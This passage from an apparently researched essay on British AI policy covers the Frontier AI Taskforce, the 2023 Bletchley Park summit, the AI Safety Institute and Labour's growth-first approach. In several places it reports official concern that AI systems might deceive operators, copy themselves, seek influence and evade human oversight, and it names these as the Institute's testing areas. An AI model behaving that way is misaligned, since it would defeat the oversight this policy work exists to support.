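- The same director, Holden Karnofsky, later advised the Alignment Research Center.
- Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's firm in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round.

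DSIT did not respond to questions about how it handled such interests. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier from the same month, repeats the point about Clifford's investors.

These links differ in kind. A researcher who has lived on grants for studying AI catastrophe probably believes in the danger and has a career that depends on others believing in it, which is a reason to consult sceptics too. It does not mean that the researcher serves the interests of OpenAI or Google, which would lose money if governments acted on the most alarming predictions. Clifford's position is closer to an ordinary conflict of interest, since he had reason to stay on good terms with Hassabis. But the money went from DeepMind's founders into his firm, so it gave him no stake in DeepMind's profits.

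Byline Times also pointed out that Christiano sat on the board of a research group that had taken $5 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur then on trial for fraud. The connection may have been embarrassing, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

Hogarth's own investments were a more practical problem. He told the Lords that he had reviewed them all with Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, and had agreed to sell some valuable holdings to take an unpaid job. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, suggested publishing the details for his own protection. Munby (2023) declined in a letter of 19 October, because the agreement was commercially sensitive, and wrote that she and Hogarth were still "putting in place" measures for each holding. Four months earlier the government had promised that the measures would apply from the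 start of his role. The UK government later published a list of his interests, including his partnership in the investment firm Plural, and described the measures. The delay doesn't prove that anything improper happened, but in the months before the summit outsiders had to rely on the department's assurances.

### The complaint from civil society

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, campaigners and academics sent Sunak an open letter about the summit. They included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and trade union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces the main passages for Connected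 by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated the letter.

They wanted ministers to deal with algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile people by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They did not dismiss long-term dangers, and argued that solving present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, another of the coordinators, added that British public bodies were themselves exposing people to error and bias through automated decisions. A focus on frontier models therefore spared both the government and the companies some scrutiny.

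The complaint continued in 2025 with AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*. The paper accepts that long-term risks are serious, but argues that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) attract "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Critics have suggested that talk of catastrophe might help big developers in two ways. It could distract officials from present harms, for which the companies might have to pay. It could also lead to safety rules so expensive that only the largest firms could follow them, which Byline Times called "pulling up the drawbridge". Lawrence told the Lords that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed so that competitors would not disrupt them. He saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to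 serve the firms it is supposed to oversee.

Similarly, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that released its models openly, wanted funding to support smaller developers as well as frontier models, which came from "two, three or maybe four companies" around San Francisco. Brooks had a commercial interest in this. He nevertheless welcomed the Taskforce and Hogarth's appointment, which gives some reason to doubt that the Taskforce served only the largest companies.

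### Hogarth's answers to the Lords

The main defence of the Taskforce's staffing is that few other people could do the work. Hogarth said that private companies had driven progress in AI for a decade and had drawn brilliant academics out of universities. By September he had hired ten people with frontier expertise, although companies would pay them ten times as much. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that he thought his hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government.

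Lawrence was "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise. He had advised it for seven years, had sat on its AI Council and considered himself at the frontier. He also mentioned two publicly funded research hubs, one for trustworthy autonomous systems and one for responsible AI, which had received about £30 million each but very little attention. Both men may have been right. Britain had many experts in machine learning, but far fewer who had trained or tested the largest language models, and those few had mostly learned to do it inside the companies or in the safety groups that worked with them. This explains why the Taskforce hired alignment researchers to run its tests, but deciding what to test for requires other kinds of knowledge.

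Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, pressed Hogarth on this, noting that there was "no ethicist on your advisory board" and nobody from civil society. Mary Warnock, whose inquiry in the 1980s led to Britain's rules on embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding could not see how AI researchers alone would build good safeguards. Hogarth asked for patience, since he was only 11 weeks into the job and would announce more members. He pointed to Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, as someone who saw what happened when patients diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. She was well placed to talk about medicine, but less well placed to talk about the use of algorithms in policing, credit decisions or dismissals.

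He had a better answer on national security. He said cyber-attacks and biological attacks came first because people in the field were already warning of large increases in risk. Other harms, and the opportunities of AI, would follow, in what he called "a sequencing challenge". The director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser did not owe their positions to AI companies or to effective altruism, and the state had its own reasons to worry about hackers and pathogens. If a small circle had captured the Taskforce to promote fears of runaway AI, its chair would probably have put that danger first when he spoke to Parliament, but he put misuse first. Lawrence asked why, if security was the priority, the work was not in the Ministry of Defence.

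The Taskforce also worked on societal harms. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. This work had an unsteady start, as Hogarth reported in February 2024 that Chowdhury would not continue in her role, just over three months after he announced her recruitment. But Krueger, the alignment researcher, left at the same time, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, arrived to lead work on societal impacts. This became one of the Institute's four areas of testing, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards.

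### Influence, dependence and capture

Guest lists and staff lists are good evidence of whom the government heard from. The heads of three companies discussed existential threats with the Prime Minister in May 2023, while trade unions and rights groups had no comparable place in the Taskforce. But the lists can't show that the companies changed a minister's mind, let alone that they won a decision against the public interest. That would require drafts, minutes or messages showing that ministers gave up something they wanted because a company objected.

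The one known such case concerns access to models. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the three companies had promised "early or priority access", but officials had not settled what this meant. According to TIME, officials then asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They also wanted assurances that company employees would not watch the tests, and the companies agreed not to log them.

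A captured government would not have made the first demand. But officials concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies, because the whole programme relied on their cooperation. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that "it is hard to avoid that kind of relationship" while access is voluntary. This is better described as dependence than capture, but dependence can still make a regulator more lenient, since a body that needs favours from a company has reason to be careful about criticising it.

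The "drawbridge" theory is a poor explanation of what happened in 2023. Ministers imposed no safety rules, so they created no barrier for small competitors. They had also decided against new legislation by the time of the March white paper, so the May meeting cannot explain that decision. Officials had already written about misaligned AI in the 2021 strategy, so the government did not need a company to introduce it to the idea of losing control. The theory that the companies gained from distraction is more plausible, since the summit put frontier risks ahead of bias and surveillance. But even if that suited the companies, it does not show that they caused it.

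Sunak's and Clifford's later jobs have made the suspicion harder to dispel. In September 2025 ACOBA, the committee that vets the jobs of former ministers, issued advice on a paid post for Sunak as senior adviser to Anthropic (*Business appointment application*, 2025). A year later Clifford took a role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that officials had agreed safeguards in August, but that Clifford had since decided to resign as ARIA's chair.

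A job in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence of a motive in 2023, when neither man could have counted on getting it. It does confirm that people moved easily between Downing Street and the companies. But those ties did not guarantee cooperation. A week after Clifford's new role became public, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing.

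## The view that the summit was meant to raise Britain's standing

Some observers explained the Bletchley Park summit by diplomacy and party politics, because a Prime Minister who believed the experts, or who listened too closely to the companies, could have set up a testing team without holding a summit. In their view, Britain needed a new international role after leaving the European Union in 2020, and Rishi Sunak needed an achievement before an election that he had to hold by January 2025. AI safety suited both purposes, because no other government had specialised in it.

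### Washington and London, June 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, has one sentence on the previous week's extinction warning and far more on Britain's attractions: an AI sector worth £3.7 billion a year, new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the decision of Palantir, an American data company, to make Britain its European base for AI. Officials also wrote that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely".

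As well as a summit, Sunak wanted a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported critics' view that Brexit had made Britain less influential. American and EU officials had met in Sweden the month before to discuss AI safeguards without Britain, which gave Sunak a practical reason to create his own forum.

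Sunak made the link with Brexit himself at the White House on 8 June. He acknowledged that some people had wondered what kind of partner Britain would be outside the EU, and said it could now regulate technologies such as AI "more quickly and flexibly". A BBC reporter asked whether the leaders' new economic agreement was an admission that the Conservatives had failed to get the full trade deal they wanted. Sunak did get the support he wanted on AI. President Biden (2023) said in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* that America was "looking to Great Britain to help lead that effort" and that there was no country it had greater faith in.

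Four days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told technology companies that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The ambition was odd because his government planned no AI law. He presented safety as part of a plan to make Britain the best country in the world for technology, and reminded them that growth was one of his five priorities.

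He also told them that the Taskforce's £100 million was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Ministers had first presented the money mainly as a way to promote growth, and redescribing it as safety spending let Britain claim to lead the world with a fairly ordinary industrial programme.

### What observers made of his motives

The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reported that Chris Smyth of The Times thought Sunak had three aims for the summit, and "only one of them has much to do with artificial intelligence". The other two were proving that Britain had recovered from its "post-Brexit meltdown" and the "raw politics" of hosting world leaders. Hardman, in *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?*, also linked Sunak's wish to take a leading part in the conversation to the country's identity after Brexit.

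Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, gave a more careful account in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), published on the day of Sunak's October speech. He suggested that a Prime Minister with perhaps less than a year left in office might see AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy, and as a welcome distraction from problems at home. That could explain why Sunak rushed to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. But Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word, because the summit was unlikely to win many votes. It could even damage his legacy if he later seemed to have overreacted.

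Gill's objection weakens the electoral version of the theory more than the rest of it. A leader can want a place in history, or a part in decisions alongside Washington, without expecting voters to care. These writers inferred ministers' motives without a document in which a minister admitted to one. But Sunak was clearly thinking about national standing, because he brought up Brexit and British leadership in his own speeches.

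### An agenda of two risks

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* set out the summit's scope in advance. Officials wanted a small meeting of around 100 participants, focused on misuse and loss of control. The document described loss of control only as a danger from advanced AI that people would try to align with their own values.

They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. They thought other international bodies and each country's own government could deal with these better, and listed work already under way at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7.

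That list is some of the best evidence for the view that the summit was meant to raise Britain's standing. Britain could be the host on frontier AI, whereas on bias or privacy it would have been one of many countries involved, and the EU was already writing a law. Britain could also bring in countries that existing international groups left out. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from a research institute in Washington, counted nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

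But the gap explains only why Britain chose frontier AI, not why officials put loss of control on the agenda alongside misuse. A summit on misuse alone, covering hacking and pathogens, would have been just as new and much easier to defend. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that limiting the agenda to misuse and loss of control "artificially limits the relevance of the Summit". A host who cared only about prestige would have had good reason to avoid that criticism.

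### The invitation to China

In June, Sunak talked about working with "likeminded allies". By October he had invited China. In his speech at the Royal Society, he said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was the right thing to do even if it was not easy.

Members of Rishi Sunak's own party objected to his inviting China. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), the former Prime Minister Liz Truss wrote asking him to reconsider. The same article argued that the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance, but only if Britain handled China delicately.

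Britain's solution was to welcome China publicly on the first day and say little about its attendance on the second. China's ministry of science and technology said its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the official photograph. China is also missing from the testing agreement reached that day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

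Prestige is a good explanation for this arrangement. A joint text with both America and China would be a first for either Washington or Brussels, while the photograph would reassure allies and Conservative MPs. But anyone who seriously believed that an AI system could escape human control would also have wanted China there, since a system built in Beijing would be no easier to contain than one built in California. The invitation is therefore consistent with both prestige and fear of losing control, but electoral calculation explains it poorly because it annoyed Sunak's own side.

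### Regulation and jobs in Sunak's October speech

Sunak's Royal Society speech warned about superintelligence, but much of it was about growth. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and called this a point of principle. His reasons were that his government wanted to encourage innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

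He has held to this since. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, wrote that his view of AI had "softened considerably", citing his remark to her the month before that the right thing was not to regulate. His tone may have changed, but he had already said the same about regulation in 2023.

The position was hard to reconcile with his wish for international influence. In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, Gill and Shepley (2023) warned that if America and the EU worked together on detailed rules, a country that regulated lightly at home could have little say in them.

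Sunak also made an economic case for safety. He said that sharing the Institute's work with the world was morally right and "also the right thing economically", because leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain more of the jobs and investment from the technology. In the same speech he announced £100 million, as much as the Taskforce had received, to speed up the use of AI in treating previously incurable diseases. Growth was already part of the government's argument in 2023, but Sunak put the dangers first and presented safety as a way to reach the benefits.

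### The round table on loss of control

On 1 November the delegates split into eight round tables, four of them on risks. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable leaps in capability, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the one on loss of control. The UK government published notes in its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) after discussing them with the chairs, and added that they were not British policy.

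Teo's group began with the reassurance that people could control the AI systems of 2023 fairly easily, because the systems needed human prompts, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. The group thought future models would probably improve in all three ways. Participants thought that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially escape human oversight.

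The next sentence of the notes says there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. British government scientists had used almost the same words in the paper they published with Sunak's speech. As host, Britain published the background papers and then edited the notes, which gave it a good deal of influence over what counted as the consensus. The round table is therefore not fully independent support for the British assessment.

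The group went further than Sunak in the measures it suggested. According to its notes, it "may be suitable" to restrict some frontier development, or even pause parts of it, so that people could enjoy existing benefits while safety research continued. Success would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from evading the restrictions. The group also wanted society to settle which decisions it should never hand to an AI system, and to avoid relying on such systems too much. This was the only round table on risks that clearly discussed this passive route to loss of control, which the agenda paper had left out.

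Other delegates contested the priorities. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford, chaired the round table on society. Its members applied the language of catastrophe to present harms, describing the risks of known frontier AI as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". US Vice-President Kamala Harris made a similar point that day at the American embassy in London when, according to CSIS, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that took away an older person's healthcare plan was not existential for that person.

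### How the language changed

Delegates agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the same day. Its wording had changed since a draft dated 16 October, which Bloomberg journalists had seen. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted several passages from that draft in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The final text was published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

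| Subject | Agenda paper | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Loss of control risks" | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weight given to misuse and control | The two main subjects of the summit | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
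| Worst outcome | Loss of life, mentioned only under misuse | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of that harm | "the most potentially dangerous capabilities of AI" | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Bias, privacy and human rights | Best left to other forums | Not among the passages that Bloomberg quoted | "critically important", with an affirmation of "necessity and urgency" |

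The biggest change was to the draft's warning that AI systems might themselves seek influence and work to reduce human control. By November negotiators had replaced this with "issues of control", a phrase that could describe anything from a rogue superintelligence to a badly designed product. The Declaration does not contain the words "loss of control", "existential" or "extinction". It does keep "catastrophic" and the reference to alignment, so readers who knew the field could still recognise the idea.

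Negotiators also widened the text to affirm the importance of fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight, refer twice to disinformation, and promise help to developing countries. Fortune (2023) called these additions broad but said they acknowledged many people's worries about AI's immediate impact. Negotiators also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a term British ministers had used in the title of their white paper.

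The surviving evidence does not show who asked for the softer wording. The European Commission is an unlikely source, because according to Milligan and Deutsch it wanted the common approach to cover loss of control. Texts that 28 countries and the EU must all accept usually become vaguer, and Sunak had a strong interest in getting every signature. If he had cared more about the warning than about the agreement, he might have held out for the October sentence and lost some signatures. But a weak joint statement can also be useful to someone worried about the risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, welcomed the degree of consensus between countries as different as Kenya, America and China, and added in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that the real test would be whether they cooperated on concrete steps.

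### The Institute and the scientific report

On 2 November the government launched the AI Safety Institute and published its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the foreword, Michelle Donelan quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked at Bletchley with Alan Turing: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

In the more sober plans that followed, officials made loss of control one of the four areas for early testing. They wanted to test whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people tried to intervene. They also considered tracking whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones. The Institute's scope included both safety and security.

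Officials wrote that the Institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release models. It had no power to block the release of a model, and it depended on companies for access. In return for these limits, the government made an unusually long promise to continue the Taskforce's 2024–2025 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed that much public money.

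Ministers also used the launch of the safety institute to promote Britain. They wrote that it would "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety", and officials collected endorsements from companies and foreign governments. America and Singapore agreed to partnerships. Germany was less enthusiastic, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new body. America had announced its own safety institute earlier that week, prompting some debate about whether it had upstaged Britain, the summit's host.

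The other lasting product was a scientific report. Sunak had compared his idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries. His team was to summarise existing research without recommending policies, and the Institute would supply the secretariat. Bengio had signed the extinction statement and already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, so the government was putting a scientist worried about AI in charge. The international panel and the ban on recommendations limited how far he could press his own views.

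The same summary records proposals that went well beyond what Britain wanted. Several participants expected that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary promises into law. Some suggested treating certain models as dangerous until developers had proved them safe. The delegates left these ideas for later summits.

A week after the summit, Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the results near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. But he thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership, and that its influence might already have peaked. He also noted that driverless cars and possible cures for cancer had dominated the prime-time news, which he thought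 would please Sunak.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Ministers had promised to respond to the consultation on their white paper by the end of 2023, but did not do so until February 2024. They again sorted the risks of the most capable models into three groups, but now called the third "autonomy risks". They accepted that every country would eventually need legislation to deal with such models, but Sunak's government never introduced a bill. Ministers said Britain would legislate once it understood the risks better, and would rely on existing regulators and voluntary commitments until then.

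In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The organisers dropped "Safety" from the name and presented innovation and inclusion as equal in importance to safety. Judging by headlines, safety was already receiving less attention under the Conservatives, two months before Labour took office.

The agreements made at the Seoul summit count against this view. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that described AI systems evading human oversight through manipulation, deception or copying themselves without permission. The statement was much closer to the October draft than to the Bletchley Declaration. China had endorsed the vaguer text at Bletchley but did not sign this one. On 22 May, the summit's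 second day, Sunak called a general election for 4 July, which he lost.

### Prestige and the technical team

The wish to raise Britain's standing explains much of the summit's form and timing, including the haste, the choice of Bletchley Park, the repeated claims to be first in the world, and the willingness to weaken a text so that more countries would sign. Nothing officials wrote about loss of control required an international meeting by November 2023, because they did not think that year's models could escape control.

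This view explains the Institute less well. A government that wanted only to look like a leader could have settled for a small secretariat, an annual conference and a famous chair. By February 2024, Hogarth reported, the Institute had 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year and had begun testing companies' models before release. It tested whether the models could replicate themselves, deceive people and create more powerful models. Most of this work was confidential and hard to explain to voters.

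Those who think the summit was meant to raise Britain's standing can reply that this standing came from the researchers. Companies had reason to share models with Britain, and the US government had reason to work with it, because British officials could make good use of the access. This is probably right, but it changes the theory. If Britain could gain influence only by becoming good at testing AI, then ministers who wanted influence had a reason to take the technical work seriously, whatever they privately believed about superintelligence.

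The Institute's later history is not enough to establish what Sunak wanted. It outlasted his government and is now called the AI Security Institute. His successors got no credit for the Bletchley summit, so they must have had their own reasons for keeping the Institute.

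## The view that Labour put economic growth first

Labour came to office in July 2024 promising economic growth, with little public money to pay for it. On one view, this is enough to explain why ministers said less about losing control of AI, even if they had not changed their minds about the danger. They judged each policy by what it could do for growth, and AI looked like a way to raise growth largely with private money.

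Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, came close to saying this himself. In a written statement that January, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), he listed what Labour had promised voters, including a faster-growing economy and better public services, and wrote that this purpose had "fundamentally shaped our approach to AI".

Labour had organised its programme around five missions. *A 'restless and relentless' government* (Markson, 2025) lists growth first, ahead of clean energy, crime, opportunity and health. On 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election, Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the UK government's press release, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, called growing the economy "our number one mission".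 Officials cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year and warned that the gains might come gradually, but did not mention safety.

Safety was also missing from the UK government's instructions to Clifford, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Ministers asked him how Britain could build a competitive AI sector, how firms and public bodies could use AI more, and which reforms to data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation would help.

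Kyle told Parliament more than he told the press. In his written statement of the same day, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he repeated Labour's promise of a law on the most powerful models and said this law would give the Institute a permanent remit. Even there, his case was partly economic, since he expected the law to end "regulatory uncertainty" and boost business confidence.

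The new ministers' emphasis on growth came from the programme they brought into office. Three weeks was too short for them to review the evidence on loss of control and reject it.

### The shelved supercomputer

In early August Kyle's department shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £800 million of this was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would have been 50 times faster than any in Britain. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which funds computing power for AI. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that £300 million the resource had already received was safe.

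DSIT said the previous government had never allocated the money. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative spokesman, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both claims could be true, because a department can underspend in one year without having set aside money for a project that runs for several.

Kyle was still annoyed about the criticism in November, when he told a House of Lords committee that the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place". Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), a report of the hearing, lists the three choices he said he had faced: cutting other parts of his budget, asking the Treasury for money it did not have, or carrying on with the "smoke and mirrors". By then the autumn budget had given his department a real-terms increase of 8.5%, so money was not equally tight everywhere.

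None of the £1.3 billion was for the Institute, so the decision is not evidence that ministers had turned against safety. It also complicates the idea that growth came before everything else, because many people in the technology industry thought the computers would have helped growth. It does show how little public money ministers thought they could spend, and so why they wanted private investors so much.

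### One adviser for two governments

TIME reported that Clifford, Sunak's summit representative and vice-chair of the Taskforce's board, led the negotiations at Bletchley. The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he joined the Institute's advisory board the day after the summit ended. He was still on it when he became Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025.

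The terms of the new job were mostly about money. Clifford could not make new investments in AI and had to stay out of public procurement decisions. He also agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, a former partner of the Taskforce, and did sell it. Officials wrote that they did not expect his role at the Institute to conflict with the new one. That may be true of his finances, but he was now supposed to attract AI companies to Britain while advising a body that tested their products, and the published terms do not cover that tension.

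Clifford's career makes it hard to argue that Labour simply replaced people who feared AI with people who wanted to promote it, because ministers kept the same adviser and asked him a different question. It also weakens the theory that he and his circle had set the agenda in 2023, since in 2024 he worked to terms that left safety out. He stepped down as Starmer's adviser at the end of July 2025 for family reasons. Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* reports that Sky News found no policy disagreement behind his departure.

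### Risk in the Action Plan

Ministers published Clifford's Plan and their response on 13 January 2025. In the launch press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the UK government advertised "a marked move from the previous government's approach". Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises technology companies, also noted a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth" in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

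Safety was still part of the government's AI policy. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Clifford listed the Institute among the country's main strengths in AI. He recommended that ministers "continue to support and grow" it so that it could expand its research, and put more money into its grants for outside safety researchers. Ministers agreed to both in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), and repeated that they intended to put the Institute on a statutory footing.

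Those two recommendations are the only ones of the 50 that deal mainly with AI safety. Ministers did not commit a specific sum to either, and left the Institute's funding to later spending reviews. They were more definite about computing. Five months after shelving £500 million for the AI Research Resource, they accepted a target of increasing its capacity at least 20 times by 2030. Clifford thought this affordable because he expected a pound to buy eight times as much computing by then. On that assumption, the chips for 20 times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much.

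Neither document mentions loss of control. Ministers came closest when they wrote of "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models. Clifford expected AI to become far more capable. He wrote that developers had trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and that a similar increase was likely by 2029. He also expected that systems would "very soon" be able to take an objective, then plan and act to achieve it. By the reasoning officials used in 2023, such systems would be closer to being able to escape human control, but Clifford used his forecast to argue for investment.

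Clifford judged that the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed much greater than the risks from the opposite. He was comparing spending too little on AI with spending too much, where the danger is mostly wasted money. His sentence could easily be misread as weighing growth against catastrophe, a comparison that appears nowhere in the Plan.

### Starmer's speech and Sunak's

In October 2023 Sunak said that the "easy speech" for him to give would be about AI's opportunities, but that the right one was about people's fears. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, spoke mostly about the opportunities. He opened with the story of Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors used AI to find the blood clot when she had a stroke.

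| | Sunak, 26 October 2023 | Starmer, 13 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Weapons, terrorism, crime, loss of control | "Safety risks", without examples |
| Position in the speech | Near the start | About a third of the way through |
| Length of the passage | About 200 words | About 80 words |
| Message about frontier companies | They should not mark their own homework | Britain wants to be their "best state partner" |
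| Regulation | "Not to rush to regulate" | "Test and understand AI before we regulate it" |

Starmer's 80 words include those in which he praised the last government for setting up the Institute, promised to build on it, and announced that Britain would lead an international safety test that month. The figure for Sunak leaves out his long passages on the Institute and the summit, so the real gap was wider.

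The occasions explain some of this. Sunak was speaking a week before a summit on AI safety, while Starmer was launching a plan for growth. But prime ministers choose their occasions, and Starmer chose to give a major speech on AI that focused on growth rather than on the technology's dangers.

He said he disagreed with the Conservatives because government should not "just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". This was a little unfair to Sunak, who had also promised public money for AI in medicine. The two men barely differed on regulation.

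Starmer also complained that "fears of a small risk" too often led people to miss a large opportunity. He was talking about cautious managers in public services, not estimating the chance that humanity loses control of AI. Still, he described the risk that Britain would be left behind as "far bigger".

### Trust, adoption and Anthropic

Ministers argued that safety work helps the economy. In their view, AI can raise productivity only if firms and public bodies use it, and many will not use it until they trust it. They will trust it sooner if competent people have tested it and the state is dealing with the worst abuses. Michelle Donelan had used a version of this argument in April 2023, but Labour relied on it more.

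The focus on growth even shaped the announcement of the Institute's new name. The press release of 14 February 2025 was titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (the Plan for Change was the government's overall programme). In it, the government said the renamed Institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", and that the resulting growth would put more money in people's pockets.

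The argument justifies some kinds of safety work better than others. A hospital or an accountancy firm wants to know whether a product is accurate, whether it leaks data and whether criminals can break into it. Few will ask whether next year's frontier model could deceive its operators or copy itself. Public trust may also depend on ordinary things. After the Plan's launch, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research organisation, warned that ministers would have to work hard to keep public confidence and pointed to people's strong views about how their data is used, according to ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs*.

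As evidence for the link, Clifford cited supervised trials that had helped financial start-ups and the cyber-security industry that Britain had built. These examples show that good rules can support a business sector, but not that tests for loss of control persuade anyone to buy software. If the aim is to build confidence, a test that reveals something frightening also creates a problem for the government.

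In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to find out how AI could improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. Ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading companies. The deal was arranged by the Sovereign AI unit, which Clifford had recommended a month earlier to win Britain a larger stake in frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would explore how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and would keep working with the Institute to evaluate AI capabilities.

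The government was therefore testing Anthropic's models while seeking the company's help with growth. The press release gives no sign that one depended on the other. But the Institute already relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and now another part of DSIT wanted their help too.

Labour's focus on growth explains why ministers presented the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as economic policy, but not why they thought it needed a new name, since the Action Plan had praised the institute under its old one.

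### The case for growth and the suspicion about investors

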